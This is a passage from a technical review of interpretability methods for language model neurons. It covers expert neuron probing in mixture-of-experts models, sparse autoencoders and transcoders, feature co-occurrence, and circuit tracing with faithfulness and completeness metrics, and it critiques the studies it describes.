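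Groups may also be easier than single neurons to follow through training. In models the researchers trained from scratch, the ranking of functional groups had largely settled after about 15% of training, while the ranking of single neurons took until about 75%. The ranking of random groups settled more slowly than that of functional groups, so averaging over many neurons doesn't fully explain the difference.

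### Neurons inside models with a router

Many current language models are mixtures of experts, and their neurons might be easier to interpret because each expert handles only some of the tokens. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared expert neurons with dense ones across 12 models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX and code. For each concept, they trained sparse probes on one to 64 neurons in every layer and every expert. They reported the best layer's F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives found.

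A single neuron in the best expert often did nearly as well as 64 neurons, while a single neuron in a dense model did much worse than a larger set. The gap was wider in models that use a smaller share of their experts per token. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token, beat the dense OLMo-7B. The researchers conclude that sparse routing makes neurons less polysemantic, meaning less likely to respond to several unrelated concepts.

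The design favors the experts because each expert's probe uses only the tokens that the router sent to that expert, so the router has already done part of the sorting. Suppose 95% of an expert's tokens are examples of the concept. A classifier that always predicts "yes" would then have an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.67 on balanced data. A near-perfect score could therefore come from the router instead of the neuron, unless the researchers rebalanced the classes after filtering.

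The second advantage is that the mixture-of-experts score is the highest score among many experts. Each concept started with 5,000 tokens. In a model that uses 6% of its experts per token, the average expert receives about 300 of them, which leaves 75 for the held-out test. Taking the best result from hundreds of tests this small will raise the score by chance. Both advantages grow as routing becomes sparser, so they could produce the reported trend. A fairer comparison would split the dense model's tokens into as many subsets, probe each one, and take the best score.

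Herbst and colleagues also treated whole experts as units. A language model labelled each expert from the 20 text sequences in which the expert's output was largest, and a second model used the label to tell new positive examples from negative ones. For most experts, the second model's F1 score was above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE's last layer promotes closing brackets in LaTeX. They conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks, not broad subjects, partly because experts look more specialised when tokens are sorted into 5,000 clusters than into 10. But they measured specialisation with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which merging clusters cannot raise, so finer clusters will nearly always make experts look more specialised.

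To test the labels further, they wrote prompts that should trigger a given expert and estimated how much its output added to the score of the expected next word. The labelled expert was usually among the top eight contributors in its layer. But OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per token, so this shows little more than that the router picked the expert. On control prompts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% under uniform routing.

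This test estimates contributions without changing anything in the model. In models with a real router, researchers can test causal routing much more directly by sending a token to a different expert and measuring the effect on the prediction.

### Features learned by a second network

Single neurons are poor units if a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons, an arrangement called superposition. In this made-up example, two neurons represent three concepts:

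| Text | Activations | Bit pattern | Active feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | (3, 1) | 11 | 1 |
| Computer code | (1, 3) | 11 | 2 |
| French | (2, 2) | 11 | 3 |

The bit pattern is the same for all three, because the difference is in the ratio of the activations. A sparse autoencoder can separate them. From an activation vector v, it computes the feature strengths

f = ReLU(W_enc (v − b_pre) + b_enc)

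and then reconstructs v as a weighted sum of the features' directions. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping most entries of f at zero. There are usually several times as many features as numbers in v, so each one can specialise.

The preference for few features is an assumption about the model. Text that is half legal and half code would also give (2, 2) in the example, but the autoencoder would represent it as French, because its training favors using one feature over two.

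An autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the network. A transcoder has the same form but maps the feedforward layer's input to its output, so it describes a possible way to compute the layer's function. Like the original layer, it outputs a weighted sum of fixed vectors, but it has more units and fewer of them are active at once. Transcoders are the more natural choice for studying conditional computation because each feature has a condition (its input weights) and an effect (its output vector).

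The causal test is to remove or strengthen one feature's contribution and measure the change in the prediction. The method requires training a new network for each layer, and the result is an approximation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several known problems. The part of the activation that the features fail to reconstruct is hard to interpret and may still affect the prediction. One concept can split into several narrower features. A general feature can also fail to fire on inputs where a more specific feature fires, which researchers call absorption. For example, a feature for words beginning with "s" might stay off for "short" because "short" has its own feature.

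### Whether features miss relations between neurons

Anyone with the activations of a dictionary's features can measure relations between the features by counting how often two of them fire together and comparing the count with chance. This is simpler than with GELU neurons, because an inactive feature is usually exactly zero and needs no chosen threshold. One argument for bit patterns is that they show relations between units, such as N2123 firing when the consensus neurons don't. A plain list of features leaves such relations out, but this isn't a limit of the dictionary method.

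Boix-Adsera points out that some autoencoders find the active features in the same way that a standard mixture-of-experts router picks experts, by multiplying the input by a matrix and keeping the k largest results. The set of active features at a token is therefore already a kind of routing pattern.

Testing whether rare features exclude each other takes more data, however. In a sample of 500,000 tokens, two independent features that each fire on 1% of tokens should fire together on about 50, so finding no overlap would be evidence of exclusion. If each fires on only 0.1% of tokens, the expected overlap is 0.5 tokens, and finding none is uninformative. Raising the expected overlap to 50 would take 50 million tokens. There are also more pairs to check, since 24,576 features form about 302 million pairs, compared with 4.7 million for the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 Small layer.

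The ratio of observed to expected joint firing is a better measure here than exclusivity, because two unrelated features that each fire on 1% of tokens are already 99.5% exclusive.

A more serious problem is that training a dictionary can create exclusion between features that isn't in the model. In absorption, the general feature turns off exactly where the specific one turns on. An autoencoder that allows exactly k active features also creates exclusion, because one more feature can be active only if another is left out. A relation between features should therefore be attributed to the model only if it reappears in dictionaries with different sizes and random starting weights.

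Bit patterns have the advantage of coming from the model's own neurons, so a relation between them can't be a side effect of training a second network. To compare the two approaches on GPT-2 Small, a researcher could choose eight neurons and eight transcoder features by the same procedure, then test which set of bits better predicts the layer's output on new articles.

### Tracing circuits through neurons

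Circuit tracing starts from one behaviour and looks for the units that produce it. Most recent work has used learned features as the units, on the assumption that a circuit of neurons would be too large. Arora and colleagues tested that assumption in Llama 3.1 8B. They used incomplete sentences where the next word is a verb that must agree with the subject. For example, "The parents" should be followed by "are", not "is". Each of the four sentence templates had 300 pairs of sentences for finding the circuit and 40 for testing it, with a singular subject in one sentence of each pair and a plural subject in the other.

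The procedure has three steps:

1. Score every neuron at every token position. The score is the difference between its activations on the two sentences, multiplied by an estimate of how much each unit of activation changes the gap between the scores of the two verb forms.
2. Keep the k neurons with the highest scores as the circuit.
3. Set all other neurons to their average activations and measure the gap again.

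Two numbers summarise the result. Let m be the verb gap in the full model, m_0 the gap with every neuron at its average, and m_C the gap with only the circuit intact:

faithfulness = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit's neurons set to their averages and all the others intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, if m is 4, m_0 is 0.5 and m_C is 3.8, faithfulness is 0.94. If the gap is 0.7 without the circuit, completeness is 0.06.

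About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect values on both measures. Neurons were therefore as sparse a basis as features from autoencoders trained on the feedforward layers' outputs. Earlier comparisons had favoured features partly because they used the 4,096 coordinates of a layer's *output* as its neurons. Each of those coordinates mixes contributions from thousands of neurons, and circuits made from them were about 100 times larger.

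The other improvement was RelP, a better way to compute the scores. It holds certain parts of the model constant at their values for the current input, including the attention weights, the normalisation's divisor and SiLU's sigmoid factors. It needs one backward pass, while the older method, integrated gradients, needed ten in these experiments. The researchers used the simplified model only to choose the neurons and ran the final tests on the original model.

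Treating the sigmoid factors as constants can make the method miss conditional computation in which a neuron matters because it keeps another neuron off. Suppose a later neuron has a gate input of −6 and a signal of 3, so its activation is about −0.04. An earlier neuron keeps the gate closed by adding −8 to its input. Without that neuron, the gate input would be 2 and the activation would be 5.28. But with the sigmoid factor fixed near zero, the method estimates the earlier neuron's effect on this activation as only about 0.03, after applying RelP's rule of halving the gradient through the product of gate and signal. The verb circuits probably miss few such neurons, or their faithfulness and completeness would be worse, but the problem could matter more for other behaviours.

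### Reading and steering a circuit

A small circuit can still be too large to read. When Arora and colleagues traced connections as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They also studied 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For that question, they traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, including groups for Dallas, Texas and naming a capital.

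They tested the groups by steering, which multiplies the neurons' activations by a chosen factor. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. They chose each group's factor from the range −4 to 4, so the results show that a group *can* change the answer but don't measure how much it normally contributes.

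In a more systematic test, the researchers scaled the activation of one neuron in layer 23 from zero to twice its normal value on all 50 questions. In most cases, this switched the top answer between the capital and the state. Removing N2123 barely changed GPT-2 Small's perplexity, but the capital neuron might also look unimportant in an average over all kinds of text. Testing N2123 on a behaviour for which it has a high score would be a better comparison.

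Tracing also suits routing in the ordinary sense better than the last-layer bit patterns do, because it can follow an effect from one layer to the next. But each circuit explains only one behaviour, so we can't learn from two hundred neurons for verb agreement which neurons a layer uses for other text.

### Choosing a method

| Question | Method | Extra training | Most important check |
|---|---|---|---|
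| Which neurons distinguish two kinds of token? | Firing rates and bit patterns | None | The same selection repeated on shuffled labels, tested on new articles |
| How much of the layer does each token need? | Groups of neurons with a router | Router; often the model too | Random groups of the same size |
| Does a group of neurons serve one function? | Perturbing the whole group | None, once the groups exist | Similar groups and unrelated functions |
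| What does an expert do in a model with a router? | Removing the expert or redirecting tokens | None | Other experts that the router often picks |
| Which concepts does the layer combine in the same neurons? | Sparse autoencoder or transcoder | One network per layer | Next-token loss with the reconstruction in place |
| Which neurons produce a particular behaviour? | Circuit tracing | None | Faithfulness and completeness on new prompts |
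| Does changing a bit pattern change the processing? | Copying activations between tokens | None | Matched sets of other neurons |
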